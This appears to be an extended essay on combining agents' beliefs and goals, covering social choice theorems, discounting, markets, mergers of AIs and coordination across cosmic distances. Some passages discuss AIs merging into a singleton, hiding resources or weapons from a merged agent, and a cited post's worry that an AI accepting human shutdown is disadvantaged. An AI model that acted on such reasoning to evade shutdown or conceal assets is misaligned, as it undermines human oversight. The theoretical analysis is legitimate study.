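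The agent could choose X if it favoured one member. With 75% of the weight on A's utility and a probability of 75% for E, it would value X at 0.625. If Y gives each member 0.89, both still prefer X. But to choose X, an agent whose probability for E lies between A's and B's must now put almost 99% of the weight on one member and share that member's beliefs. As the value of Y approaches 0.9, the agent's utility and beliefs must approach those of A or those of B.

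*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) considers procedures that form a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. It proves that if such a procedure adopts any belief that all members share and guarantees Pareto-optimal decisions, one member must dictate the group's beliefs. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that dictatorship also follows in Savage's framework when members' beliefs differ. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to more general preferences, so relaxing the assumption of expected utility is unlikely to be enough to avoid it.

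### Agreement for opposite reasons

One response is that the group shouldn't always do what its members unanimously want. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to dying. If each is 85% sure he will win, each expects a utility of 0.1 and prefers to fight. But their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins, and at least one of them is badly mistaken about his chances. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity.

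The same thing can happen when a group chooses its constitution. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters support an amendment and others oppose it. Each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view, so everyone wants a two-thirds rule. Members may agree for conflicting reasons even when they accept the same range of probabilities, as two politicians do in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025).

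Gilboa and his co-authors propose that the Pareto condition should apply only when all members agree on the probability of each outcome under each option. They prove that, with this restriction, the group's utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of their probabilities. An agent that averages both and picks plan Y therefore does not violate the restricted condition.

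Their condition can still lead to a mistake when members have different information. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses this problem, which Mongin and the economist Marcus Pivato called complementary ignorance. Suppose exactly one of three stores of matter has survived. A has learned that it isn't the first, and B has learned that it isn't the second. Each gives the third store a probability of one half, so they agree about any bet on it, and the averaging agent also gives it one half. But their combined information shows that the third store survived.

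Lee and colleagues' model of coalitions solves this problem by multiplying beliefs instead of averaging them. A rules out the first store and B rules out the second, so the third gets 100% of the probability.

Averaging also gives different results depending on whether the members' beliefs are averaged before or after they receive new information. The averaging agent gives the three stores probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. If everyone then learns that the first store is gone, the agent gives the third store two-thirds if it updates its own beliefs, but three-quarters if it averages the members' updated beliefs. With multiplication, the order makes no difference. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that, given a minimal Pareto condition and continuity, a group can maximise expected utility and update correctly only if it adds its members' values and multiplies their beliefs.

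Under Dietrich's rule, the group still chooses plan Y over X, because multiplying A's and B's opposite beliefs about E gives E a probability of one half. A planner acting on the members' behalf can defend that choice by calling their agreement on X spurious. But if A and B are deciding whether to join a civilisation that will choose Y, each expects to do better under X. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) describes merged agents that add both their priors and their utilities, so with equal weights they would also choose Y.

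### Weights that follow successful predictions

If A and B write the joint policy themselves, they can get what each expects from X. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for both. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would raise one player's expected utility without lowering the other's, with each player's expected utility calculated from their own beliefs. Critch proves that every such policy maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, for some choice of starting weights. With equal weights, X scores 0.9 and Y scores 0.6, so the machine chooses X.

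The weights then change as the machine observes the world. When the players choose the policy, each player cares more about what the machine would do after observations that player considers likely. The best policy therefore multiplies each player's starting weight by the probability that the player gave to what the machine actually observes.

For example, suppose A and B each start with a weight of 0.5, and A gives a probability of 0.9 to what the machine then observes, while B gives it 0.3. Multiplying each weight by the probability gives 0.45 for A and 0.15 for B. Rescaled to add up to 1, the new weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If A and B give the same probabilities to the next observation, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1.

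This is the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, but here it also changes whose goals the machine serves. Critch illustrates it with Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will give the cake a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects a utility of 27. A robot with fixed weights can't give both people 27. If one person has more than two-thirds of the weight, it gives that person the whole cake whatever colour it sees. If neither does, it splits the cake, although at exactly two-thirds it could equally well give the favoured person all of it.

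If members have the same beliefs, they give every observation the same probability, so their weights stay fixed and the policy maximises Harsanyi's weighted sum. Critch's result therefore extends Harsanyi's theorem to members whose beliefs differ, but it does not give the group ordinary beliefs of its own.

Critch shows that the machine's policy as a whole still maximises expected utility in an imaginary world, where a weighted coin tossed before the machine started decides whether A or B is right about both the facts and the goal. The machine's early choices would be a poor guide to its later ones, because part of its goal depends on whose predictions come true.

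The shift in weights can also change the binding limit. In the example of minds and archives, suppose a mind is worth two archives under equal weights, so the civilisation plans 25 of each. Before it builds anything, an observation raises A's weight to 0.75. A mind is now worth six archives, so the civilisation runs 30 minds, builds no archives and is no longer limited by matter, although its stock and its members' values haven't changed.

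Critch assumes that the members know each other's beliefs and don't wish to revise their own after learning them. In practice, Alice may think Bob knows something useful and offer him influence in exchange for that knowledge. Members may also lie about their beliefs to gain weight. A Pareto-optimal policy isn't necessarily acceptable to everyone, since a policy that serves only Alice can be Pareto optimal. The members still have to bargain over the starting weights, and each may have a better alternative outside the agreement.

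### Members with different patience

If members discount the future at different rates, their weights shift over time even without surprises. Suppose two members start with equal weights, and one discounts the future at 1% a year and the other at 5%. A benefit worth 1 in year 100 is worth about 0.37 today to the patient member and 0.0076 to the impatient one, so the patient member has about 98% of the weight in decisions about that year. Even a patient member who starts with only 1% of the weight has half of it after about 118 years.

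The group is more patient about the distant future than the near future. With equal starting weights, it discounts benefits by about 3% over the first year but only about 1.1% between years 100 and 101. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study a group that divides a supply of goods among its members at every date. An efficient plan gives impatient members more in the early years and patient members more later. Gollier and Zeckhauser prove that the group's discount rate is an average of the members' rates, with more weight on members who are more tolerant of changes in their consumption. If people become more tolerant of such changes as they consume more, which economists usually assume, the group's rate is lower for more distant dates.

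So the most patient member won't always decide how the group saves. In Gollier and Zeckhauser's model, a patient member who insists on consuming the same amount every year has no influence on the group's discount rate. It depends only on the impatient members, who are willing to let their consumption vary from year to year.

A falling discount rate can lead a group to reverse its decisions. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives an example in which each day of delay reduces a benefit's value by 50% for Constantine and 20% for Patience. They choose whatever gives the highest total utility. Ten units each today are worth 20 in total, and 15 units each tomorrow are worth 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day later, 10 units each are worth 13 and 15 units each are worth 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. When the next day comes, they face the original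 choice again and take the 10, although neither has changed how they value delay.

Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem extends beyond adding utilities. If members with different discount rates share the same stream of benefits, any collective utility function that respects their unanimous preferences must either be time inconsistent or follow a single member's preferences. When participants in their experiments chose for groups whose members had different discount rates, about three-quarters showed a bias towards the present and fewer than 2% were time consistent.

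### Keeping a plan to save

The same reversal can ruin a plan to conserve resources. Suppose a civilisation has two members, with annual discount rates of 1% and 5%. It must use its store in year 100 or year 101, and the store will grow from 100 units to 102 if it waits. Each unit is worth 1 to each member when it is used. In year 0, with equal weights, using the store in year 100 is worth a total of about 37.7 and using it in year 101 is worth about 38.1, so the civilisation plans to wait. If it gives the members equal weights again in year 100, using the store at once is worth 200 and waiting is worth only about 198, so it abandons the plan.

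The civilisation can avoid this by keeping to its original bargain. Millner and Heal (2016) argue in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines two requirements. Time consistency means a plan that is best today is still best when the time comes to carry it out. Time invariance means the group judges the future the same way at every date, as it does when it restores equal weights. A group whose members have different discount rates can't have both without a dictator, but it can have time consistency if it lets the members' weights change.

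They show that each year the group must multiply every member's weight by that member's discount factor, which is 1 divided by 1.01 or 1.05 here, and rescale the weights to add up to 1. By year 100, the patient member has about 98% of the weight and the civilisation waits, as it planned. This resembles Critch's rule, with discount factors in place of predictions. In both cases, later weights follow from what the members agreed at the start.

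Millner and Heal also question what the experiments show. Jackson and Yariv's participants chose between fixed streams of benefits only once, so nobody could carry out a plan or abandon it. Millner and Heal cite research by Adams and colleagues, who found that household spending often fits a consistent plan whose weights shift over time.

Whether members will accept the shift depends on what they gained earlier. Millner and Heal describe twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who insists on time invariance gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada to make their remaining shares equal again. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha. By the same reasoning, an impatient member who used more of the civilisation's resources early on has no obvious claim to equal weight in year 100.

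The case is different when new people make the decision. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, successive generations decide how much oil to extract from a common deposit. Each generation contains some people who care a lot about the future and some who care less. Only the people alive at the time have a vote. Time invariance then describes their behaviour better, even if it isn't how they ought to behave.

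A civilisation that starts afresh like this can save only if it trusts its successors to wait. Suppose a store grows by 2% a year with no deadline, and the civilisation must use it all at once. With equal weights and discount rates of 1% and 5%, using the store now is better than waiting for any period up to 61 years, but worse than waiting 62 years or longer. Each generation will therefore use the store if it expects the next one to, and save it if it expects later generations to wait long enough.

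## Trading with each other or merging into one agent

Members with different goals can also divide their stock into private property and trade it at prices that balance supply and demand, so that each can pursue its own goal with what it owns. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, proved that a competitive market's outcome maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi's theorem gives a coherent group's utility function the same form, so a trading civilisation may already act like one agent without anyone planning it.

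Negishi's weight for each member is inversely proportional to their marginal utility of income, which is the utility they would gain from one more unit of money. Rich members usually gain less from extra money than poor ones do, so they get more weight. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper points out that the market therefore gives the most weight to the people who need goods least.

Members buy goods until their last unit of money would bring them the same utility whatever they spent it on. That utility is their marginal utility of income. These weights divide each member's utility by it, which converts utility into money. Measured this way, one more unit of a good is worth exactly its price to everyone who buys it, so moving a unit from one buyer to another can't raise the total.

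Negishi's proof starts with arbitrary weights. He finds the allocation that maximises the weighted sum and the prices that go with it. At those prices, some members' goods cost more than their property is worth, so he lowers their weights and raises those of members with money left over. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of weights balances every budget, and the allocation with those weights is a market equilibrium.

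The proof assumes that larger-scale production is never more efficient and that members care only about their own goods. The second assumption fails for a faction that objects to what its neighbours do with their galaxies. Trade also requires property rights, and the ten owners lacked these because they could all draw freely on one stock.

### How ownership changes the apparent goal

Suppose a civilisation has 100 units of matter, 100 units of negentropy, and two members, A and B. A's utility is 0.8 times the logarithm of its matter plus 0.2 times the logarithm of its negentropy. B's is the same with the two numbers swapped. A therefore always spends 80% of its wealth on matter, and B always spends 20%. For utility functions of this type, each member's weight is its share of total wealth (GAMS 2009, a worked example for an economic modelling program).

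If A and B each own half of everything, the civilisation as a whole appears to maximise 0.5 times the logarithm of matter plus 0.5 times the logarithm of negentropy. The table shows what happens if A instead owns three-quarters of everything, or if they start with equal shares and one of them finds another 100 units of matter.

| Situation | A's share of wealth | Apparent weight on matter | Price of a unit of matter, in negentropy |
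|---|---|---|---|
| Each owns half | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A owns three-quarters | 75% | 0.65 | 1.86 |
| A finds 100 units of matter | 65% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| B finds 100 units of matter | 39% | 0.43 | 0.38 |

An observer who saw only the civilisation's totals would think it had come to care more about matter when A got richer, although neither member's tastes had changed. The last two rows show why the binding limit is hard to identify. The civilisation has the same resources in both, but matter is worth almost twice as much when A finds it. A machine that turns two units of matter into one of negentropy would be worth running after B's discovery but not after A's. We therefore need to know who will own a large find of matter to know how much it would help a trading civilisation.

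A and B could prevent this by insuring each other. If they thought each was equally likely to make the discovery, they could agree beforehand to share it. Matter would then trade for 0.5 units of negentropy whoever made the discovery, and their weights would stay equal. Maliar and Maliar (2005), in *An Analytical Construction of Constantinides' Social Utility Function*, describe the general case. If members have the same beliefs and discount rate and can insure against every possible event, their weights never change. Once they have settled who owns what at the start, their total consumption fits one utility function. Such a civilisation counts as unified, even though its members own separate property and pursue separate goals.

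We can write that function in more than one way and still be consistent with the market result. For example, we could describe A's utility as matter to the power 0.8 times negentropy to the power 0.2, which ranks A's possible purchases in the same order. The market then maximises a weighted geometric mean of the two members' utilities, as Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) explain for a broad class of utility functions. The two descriptions agree about outcomes that are certain but can disagree about gambles, so we can't infer from ordinary purchases how the civilisation would deal with risk.

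### When ownership makes no difference

In the 1950s, the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when redistributing wealth leaves a market's total demand unchanged. An Engel curve shows how much of a good a person buys at each level of wealth. Gorman's condition, as Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) summarise it, is that everyone's Engel curves for any given good must be straight lines with the same slope. Rich and poor members then spend an extra unit of wealth in the same way, so total demand doesn't depend on who has it. A and B fail this condition because A would spend most of the extra wealth on matter and B would spend most of it on negentropy.

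Oyama (2025), in *Aggregate Demand*, gives two cases that meet the condition. In the first, members have identical tastes and divide their wealth among goods in the same proportions however rich they are. In the second, they want different amounts of most goods but spend all their remaining wealth on the same good. Ten factions that each wanted a different monument would qualify if they could all afford their monuments and spent the rest of their wealth on computation.

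Even when members have identical tastes, the civilisation's utility function can depend on how wealth is divided among them. Suppose each of two members has a utility that is the sum of two terms, the square root of their living space and their computation to the power 0.8, so they tire of extra space faster than of extra computation. By Maliar and Maliar's formula for such cases, the coefficient on living space in the civilisation's function is 1.23 times the coefficient on computation when the members have equal weights. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio falls to 1.03. Concentrating wealth shifts demand towards computation because a rich member already has plenty of space.

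When Gorman's condition fails, total demand is guaranteed to keep only three properties of individual demand, as Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s. It changes without jumps as prices change, it depends only on relative prices, and the total value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they have to spend. As Özak states the theorem in *Foundations of Neoclassical Growth*, some group of ordinary consumers would produce any pattern of demand with these properties, as long as no price is too close to zero compared with the others. A group might therefore buy one bundle when it could afford a second, and later buy the second when it could afford the first, which a single consumer with ordinary preferences would never do.

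This is consistent with Negishi's result. His weights describe one equilibrium, and they change when prices change the value of each member's property. The same ownership can also lead to several equilibria with different weights.

The theorem shows only that badly behaved markets are possible. Özak notes that fairly realistic restrictions on tastes and incomes exclude many of them. But making members more alike doesn't necessarily help. Kirman (1992) reports in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that he and a colleague proved that consumers with identical tastes and almost equal incomes can still produce any of these patterns. Variety sometimes helps more, because if each person suddenly changes what they buy at a different price, the changes even out in the total.

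Kirman mainly criticises economists for modelling a whole economy as one "representative individual". A representative who fits the economy before a new policy may not fit it afterwards, because the policy affects people differently. Even one who fits in both cases can rank situations differently from the people it represents. Kirman cites an example by Michael Jerison in which two people's total purchases always match those of a single consumer. That consumer prefers one situation to another, but both people prefer the second. A utility function can therefore fit everything a civilisation buys and still violate the Pareto condition.

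Firms are easier to combine than consumers. In a competitive market where no firm directly affects another's output, economists can treat all the firms as one. Özak explains that price changes alter what consumers buy by making some richer and others poorer, but have no such effect on firms, which only maximise profit. We could therefore treat all the civilisation's factories as one producer, even when we couldn't treat their owners as one consumer.

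### Why AIs might merge

In the models above, trade is free and everyone keeps their contracts. In *trade or merge?*, Dai starts from the costs of each option. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but have more trouble getting managers and employees to serve the owners' interests. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs, and a company bears them for as long as it exists.

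Dai argues that two AIs could merge without these lasting costs by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and giving it all their property and information. Nobody would have to supervise the new AI, because its goal would be the one they had agreed on. The original AIs would need to verify that goal only once, during construction. Dai thinks this would be much easier than proving what program an existing AI is running. He concludes that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton to get the most out of cooperation.

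Other minds might not be able to combine like this, but they could agree to modify themselves to share one utility function. Somebody, perhaps a third party that both sides trusted, would have to verify the changes and enforce the agreement. Dai suspects this process would stop before it reached a singleton, because when only two groups are left, there is no third party.

Building a new agent solves part of this problem, since neither group has to trust the other to change its goals. But one of them still has to hand over its property first. They could take turns handing it over in instalments. If each starts with 100 units and hands over one at a time, a group that stops early is never more than one unit ahead. Once each has handed over 40, the new agent has 80 and each group has 60, so the new agent may be strong enough to collect the rest.

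Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives another reason to adopt a common goal. He considers agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but cooperate because each expects others who reason the same way to do so too. He argues that to get the full gains from trade, they should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, without favouring themselves.

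Suppose A and B can each produce either 10 units of value for themselves or 15 for the other. If both count their own gains double, each compares 20 with 15 and keeps the 10. If both value the other's gains as much as their own, each helps the other and both get 15. Any extra weight on their own gains will make them miss some exchanges like this. Oesterheld is moderately confident that biased weights always leave possible gains unused, but says he has no formal proof.

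A and B, however, don't need to want the same thing. Even if each cared only about itself, they could agree to produce 15 for each other, provided they could communicate and the agreement was enforceable. Traders in Negishi's market also maximise a common weighted sum without trying to. A shared goal is most useful where prices and contracts are unavailable, as they are for Oesterheld's distant agents.

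### What the parties would have to verify

*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a LessWrong post from 2023, questions whether AIs will have explicit utility functions that they could merge. It also compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans looking at each other's brain scans, and argues that we would need to understand AI systems much better before this could work.

An AI that can't write down its own goal might be able to prove that the new agent maximises the agreed function, but not that the function includes everything the AI cares about. The builders can choose a design for the new agent that is easy to check, which supports Dai's view that new agents are easier to verify than existing ones, but they can't do the same for the goals they already have.

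Merging also requires each AI to risk everything on a single verification. Suppose each would have 100 units of value alone and 120 after a successful merger, but nothing if the other had secretly taken control of the new agent. Each should merge only if it is more than 83% sure that the other hasn't done this. If they instead trade one unit at a time and stop at the first sign of cheating, neither can lose more than one unit. Trading requires more checks, but each can be much less reliable.

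Even a perfect check of the new agent's goal wouldn't reveal what its builders had kept for themselves. Suppose A has 120 units and B has 100, and the merged agent will spend half of what it receives on each of their goals. If A hands over everything, its goal gets 110 units. If A hides 20, its goal gets 100 from the merged agent plus the hidden 20. The parties could remove this incentive by weighting each goal in proportion to what its holder hands over, since A's goal would then get 120 either way. But A might still hide a weapon in case it later wanted to seize the merged agent's property. The merged agent would have to guard against that, so some of the lasting burden of supervision would return.

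### Bargaining before the merger

The parties also have to agree on the weights, and each can try to improve its bargaining position beforehand. Suppose A and B would have 100 units each if they stayed apart and 240 in total if they merged. If they split the gain equally, each gets 120. But A could first use 10 units to build a weapon that would destroy 60 of B's units if the talks failed. Without a merger, A would then have 90 and B 40, while a merger would produce 230. Splitting the gain of 100 equally gives A 140 and B 90. If both build weapons, each gets 110. Each does better with a weapon whatever the other does, so both build one, and they lose 20 units in total before they merge.

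They could avoid this waste by refusing to give anyone more weight because of a threat. But they would have to agree on what counts as a threat, and a weapon may also be useful for defence. Secrecy makes bargaining harder too. If A reveals a secret weapon to justify a larger weight, B may learn how to defend against it. B could promise in advance to accept a larger weight for A if an inspection confirmed the weapon, but A would need to be sure B couldn't break the promise.

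Equal weights won't satisfy parties who start with very different resources. In Oesterheld's example, a millionaire has no reason to compromise with a beggar if their preferences count equally, because she would devote half her resources to the beggar's wishes and get little in return. He suggests choosing weights that give everyone the same gain over no compromise, although he is unsure how to measure these gains. If A would have 90 units alone, B would have 10, and a merger would produce 120, each would gain 10, so A's goal would get 100 and B's would get 20. The merger would make most of their original inequality permanent.

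### Goals that resist averaging

Two months after *trade or merge?*, Dai found that some AIs would refuse the merger he had proposed. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008), he imagines one AI that wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. They can't both succeed, and both could fail if they fought a destructive war or took half the universe each.

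Suppose a merged agent would have a 95% chance of success with paperclips and 94% with staples. If it weighted the two goals equally, it would always choose paperclips. The staple AI can predict this, so it won't merge. It might agree to let a fair coin toss decide the new agent's goal, since that would give it a 47% chance of success. But an agent that maximises the sum of the two utilities would choose paperclips without tossing the coin. Dai concludes that rational AIs might agree to merge only into an agent that is irrational under standard decision theory. He finds the same problem when AIs have different beliefs.

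Before building the new agent, the paperclip and staple AIs could toss a coin they both trust, then give the agent only the winner's goal. The agent would have an ordinary utility function and no reason to toss again. But that function wouldn't explain why its builders had tossed the coin, and the loser would have to hand over its property after learning the result.

Oesterheld describes a similar problem in which three people own two strawberry cakes and four vanilla ones between them. One prefers vanilla, another prefers strawberry and the third likes both equally. Some ways of redistributing the cakes would make all three better off. But an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake of each flavour to whoever has the highest weighted value for it. With two flavours and three people, somebody gets nothing unless two people are tied for the highest weighted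 value. In a tie, the sum doesn't determine how much each of them gets.

This happens because each person's utility is proportional to the amount of cake they eat. If they valued each extra slice less than the one before, the agent would have reason to divide the cakes among them. Weighted sums therefore suit goals with diminishing returns better than goals that have thresholds or gain equally from each extra unit of resources. Members with either of the last two kinds of goal may need a contract that specifies their shares.

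Some restrictions on behaviour are also difficult to average. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, a later LessWrong post, considers an AI that lets a human shut down or modify it and any successor it builds. An AI without this restriction would have little reason to put its property under the control of an agent that the same human could switch off. The post raises the concern that an AI that can't merge for this reason would be at a disadvantage against those that can.

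### Staying separate under enforceable agreements

Robin Hanson has proposed law as an alternative to shared values. He suggests that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* quotes this passage and argues that AIs able to merge would have no need for laws among themselves. That depends on whether merging takes fewer resources and is safer than using law, which is uncertain because of the problems with verification and bargaining.

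An agreement that nobody can enforce may be worth little. Suppose A would have an 80% chance of conquering B in a war. They could avoid the damage by holding a lottery that gave A the same chance of taking over. But if A could attack after losing the lottery, B might have to win both the lottery and the war to survive, which would cut its chance from 20% to 4%. B would have no reason to accept the lottery unless something prevented A from attacking afterwards.

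A merger would prevent this, because A would no longer exist as a separate agent with its own army. A and B could instead build an enforcer with a narrow goal, such as punishing anyone who broke the agreement, and enough power to do so. They would verify it once, during construction, and keep their own property and goals. Contracts would then share the advantage Dai claims for mergers, that the parties only have to verify a new agent once. The enforcer would still have to watch A and B, but they wouldn't need to describe everything they cared about to build it. A mistake in its goal might also do less damage, since it wouldn't control all their property.

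Enforcement matters most when circumstances change after the parties agree. In another of Oesterheld's examples, two people will each control a distant machine that makes only one flavour of cake, but they don't yet know which. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can send one cake to themselves or 1.2 cakes to the other person. If both flavours are equally likely, each person expects a utility of 1.5 without cooperation and 2.2 if they agree to send all the cake to whoever likes it more.

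Then they learn that the machine makes vanilla. The person who prefers strawberry will get nothing under the agreement but could have a cake by breaking it. Both were right to make the agreement, but that person now wants to leave it. A merged agent with fixed weights would still follow the original plan, and so would two separate people with an enforceable contract.

A contract covers only what it mentions, so if A and B write one about the matter they already own and then discover a new source of negentropy, they will have to negotiate again. A merged agent can apply its weighted sum to the discovery immediately. It also knows everything either member knew, whereas separate owners may miss a good exchange because each conceals how much it would give up. These are the main advantages of a merger over a reliable system of contracts, but the members can no longer leave, even if they discover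 that they described their goals badly.

A and B could combine the two arrangements by giving a merged agent control of future discoveries, which are hard to cover in a contract, and continuing to trade the matter they already have.

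## Keeping a common goal across great distances and times

A merged agent starts out knowing everything its members knew, but it can't keep all that it learns shared once it spreads across many stars. Each part learns things that the others will hear about only years later. Even if the parts lose contact, they can all still want the same outcome, so the civilisation need not become divided.

Economists call a group like this a team, which Radner (2018) defines as several decision-makers who have the same interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. The theory goes back to Jacob Marschak's work, including *Elements for a Theory of Teams* (1955), and he and Roy Radner published a book on it in 1972. The members may have negotiated their shared goal, or it may be their leader's, as in some of the organisations that *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973)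 considers.

A team chooses its rules before its members know what they will observe. Each rule specifies what one member does for every observation it might make, and the team picks the combination of rules with the highest expected value under its utility function. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, stresses that a rule can use only information its member will have. Colonies that follow the best rules count as unified because one utility function explains everything they do, though an observer who knew more might still see them waste resources.

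### Two colonies and a rule set before launch

Arrow's main example adapts easily to two colonies. Suppose they are building a telescope from two equal halves, so the colony that contributes less matter determines its size. Each unit of telescope is worth 1 and needs one unit of matter from each colony. A unit of matter that a colony keeps for other uses is worth 0.3. Each colony is equally likely to find 80 or 100 units where it settles, and will know only its own stock. The table gives the total value under constant contact and under each of two rules.

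| Stocks found | Constant contact | Each contributes 80 | Each contributes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both find 100 (25%) | 100 | 92 | 100 |
| One finds 100, the other 80 (50%) | 86 | 86 | 80 |
| Both find 80 (25%) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Expected value | 88 | 86 | 85 |

The colonies should agree before launch to contribute 80 each, which gets them almost 98% of what they would get with constant contact, without exchanging a message. Raising both contributions by one unit where possible would enlarge the telescope only if both colonies had 100, which has a 25% chance, and would use one extra unit of matter on average, which is worth 0.3 elsewhere. Arrow proves that when members' stocks are independent, the best rule is always for each member to contribute its whole stock up to a ceiling that is the same for everyone.

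Now suppose the size of the telescope is fixed, but both halves must follow the same design and only one of ten designs works. Colony A will discover which one after it arrives, and colony B has no way to find out. A working telescope is worth 100 and any other is worth nothing. With constant contact, A tells B the answer and they get 100. Without contact, the best they can do is agree on a design before launch, which has a one in ten chance of being right and so an expected value of 10.

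The colonies have the same goal in both examples. In the first, neither can be wrong about the other's stock by more than 20 units, and a cautious rule limits the harm from that error. In the second, B's best choice depends entirely on something only A knows.

One message would solve the second problem if B had time to wait for it. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) model a larger team, in which a manager divides a scarce material among enterprises that each know their own production conditions. The manager announces a price, the enterprises reply with the amounts they would want at that price, and after this single exchange everyone acts. The team does exactly as well as it would if the enterprises told the manager everything they know. It still misses a share of the benefits of full communication, but that share falls towards zero as the number of enterprises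 grows.

Groves and Radner assume that production follows a quadratic formula and that conditions vary independently across enterprises, although they report approximate versions of their results for other formulas. The enterprises must also pursue the team's goal. The decisions that are best for the team don't maximise each enterprise's own profit at any common price, so separate owners trading for their own benefit would need other incentives to make them.

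The best rules can also be hard to find. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* reports that Radner found simple ones for a special case in which uncertainty follows a bell curve and costs are quadratic. But the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The founders of a million colonies might therefore have to accept rules that are good but not the best possible.

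### Faster minds in a larger world

Jacob Cannell argued in his 2011 post *Subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* that faster thinking makes the world effectively larger, because messages take longer relative to thoughts. In early human history, a message could take months to cross a continent, more than a billion times as long as the millisecond or so a neuron needs to fire. Groups came up with ideas much faster than they could share them with distant groups, so cultures and languages split. Messages now cross the world in about a quarter of a second, and Cannell thinks cultures have started to converge.

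Electronic minds might reverse this. A mind that thought a million times faster than ours would experience a year about every 30 seconds. Light would cover only 300 metres per subjective second, roughly the speed of a jet airliner, and the quarter-second message would seem to take about three days. Such minds could hold a normal conversation only with others in the same building. Cannell compares their situation to the time before the telegraph and expects their cultures to diverge. But one of his examples from that time is the Roman Empire, so delays of this length don't prevent large states.

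Cannell's claim about singletons concerns minds that think a billion times faster than ours. For them, light would travel 30 centimetres per subjective second (Cannell mistakenly gives 300), and the same message would seem to take about eight years. He concludes that singletons, and even global governments and modern markets, would be unlikely or impossible.

One commenter on the post points out that trading machines in electronic markets already decide so quickly that they can't usefully exchange information with equally fast machines more than a few kilometres away, because conditions change before the message arrives. This supports Cannell's claim that fast minds will have different information. It is weaker evidence about goals, since machines in two cities can trade for the same firm on different information.

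Other commenters reply that an electronic mind doesn't have to run at full speed. A mind travelling to another star could run slowly enough that the journey seemed short, and a whole civilisation could do the same while it waited for messages. This is easiest without rivals, because a faster mind could act before a slow one.

Fast minds might also be willing to wait. One commenter ties patience to an agent's expected lifespan and planning horizon instead of its speed of thought, and Cannell largely agrees. An agent that cares about the distant future could accept a subjective wait of eight years for an answer. It could also send long messages. One reply points out that people writing across oceans sent longer letters to make up for the delay. Another reply says that the high cost and small capacity of human messengers were a much greater handicap than a month's delay.

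One commenter questions whether singletons need communication at all. The telescope examples suggest that this depends on the singleton's task. A singleton made of many copies of one mind could follow rules set in advance and do well at tasks like the first example, but it would do badly at tasks like the second, however loyal its copies were. Cannell's argument therefore shows that fast minds would find it hard to make joint decisions quickly, but it doesn't show that they would stop wanting the same things.

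### When colonies can no longer reach each other

Over great enough distances, even slow minds face long delays. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that fills a region with a radius of 50 megaparsecs, about the size of a supercluster of galaxies. A signal would take about 326 million years to cross this region, since a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years. If the civilisation thought about 120 billion times more slowly than we do, the crossing would seem to take a day.

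But slowing down can't stop the expansion of the universe, which is accelerating and will eventually carry groups of galaxies out of each other's reach unless gravity holds them together. Sandberg and colleagues cite estimates that this will isolate the Local Group, which contains our galaxy, in about 100 billion years and typical clusters in about 120 billion. For a civilisation that thinks 120 billion times more slowly than we do, 120 billion years is one subjective year. However fast it thinks, it has time for fewer than 200 round trips across a region of this size before then. If the region is expanding, there is time for even fewer, because each trip takes longer than the last.

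How much a civilisation loses when its parts separate depends on its goal. Sandberg and colleagues give the example of a civilisation that values only knowledge shared by all its members. Such a civilisation has little reason to spread far beyond one supercluster. A civilisation that cares about happiness or beauty wherever they occur can keep spreading, because the total value is the sum of what each part achieves. It can tell each part to do its best with its own matter, and after separation it loses only the benefit of discoveries made elsewhere.

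### How a goal could last

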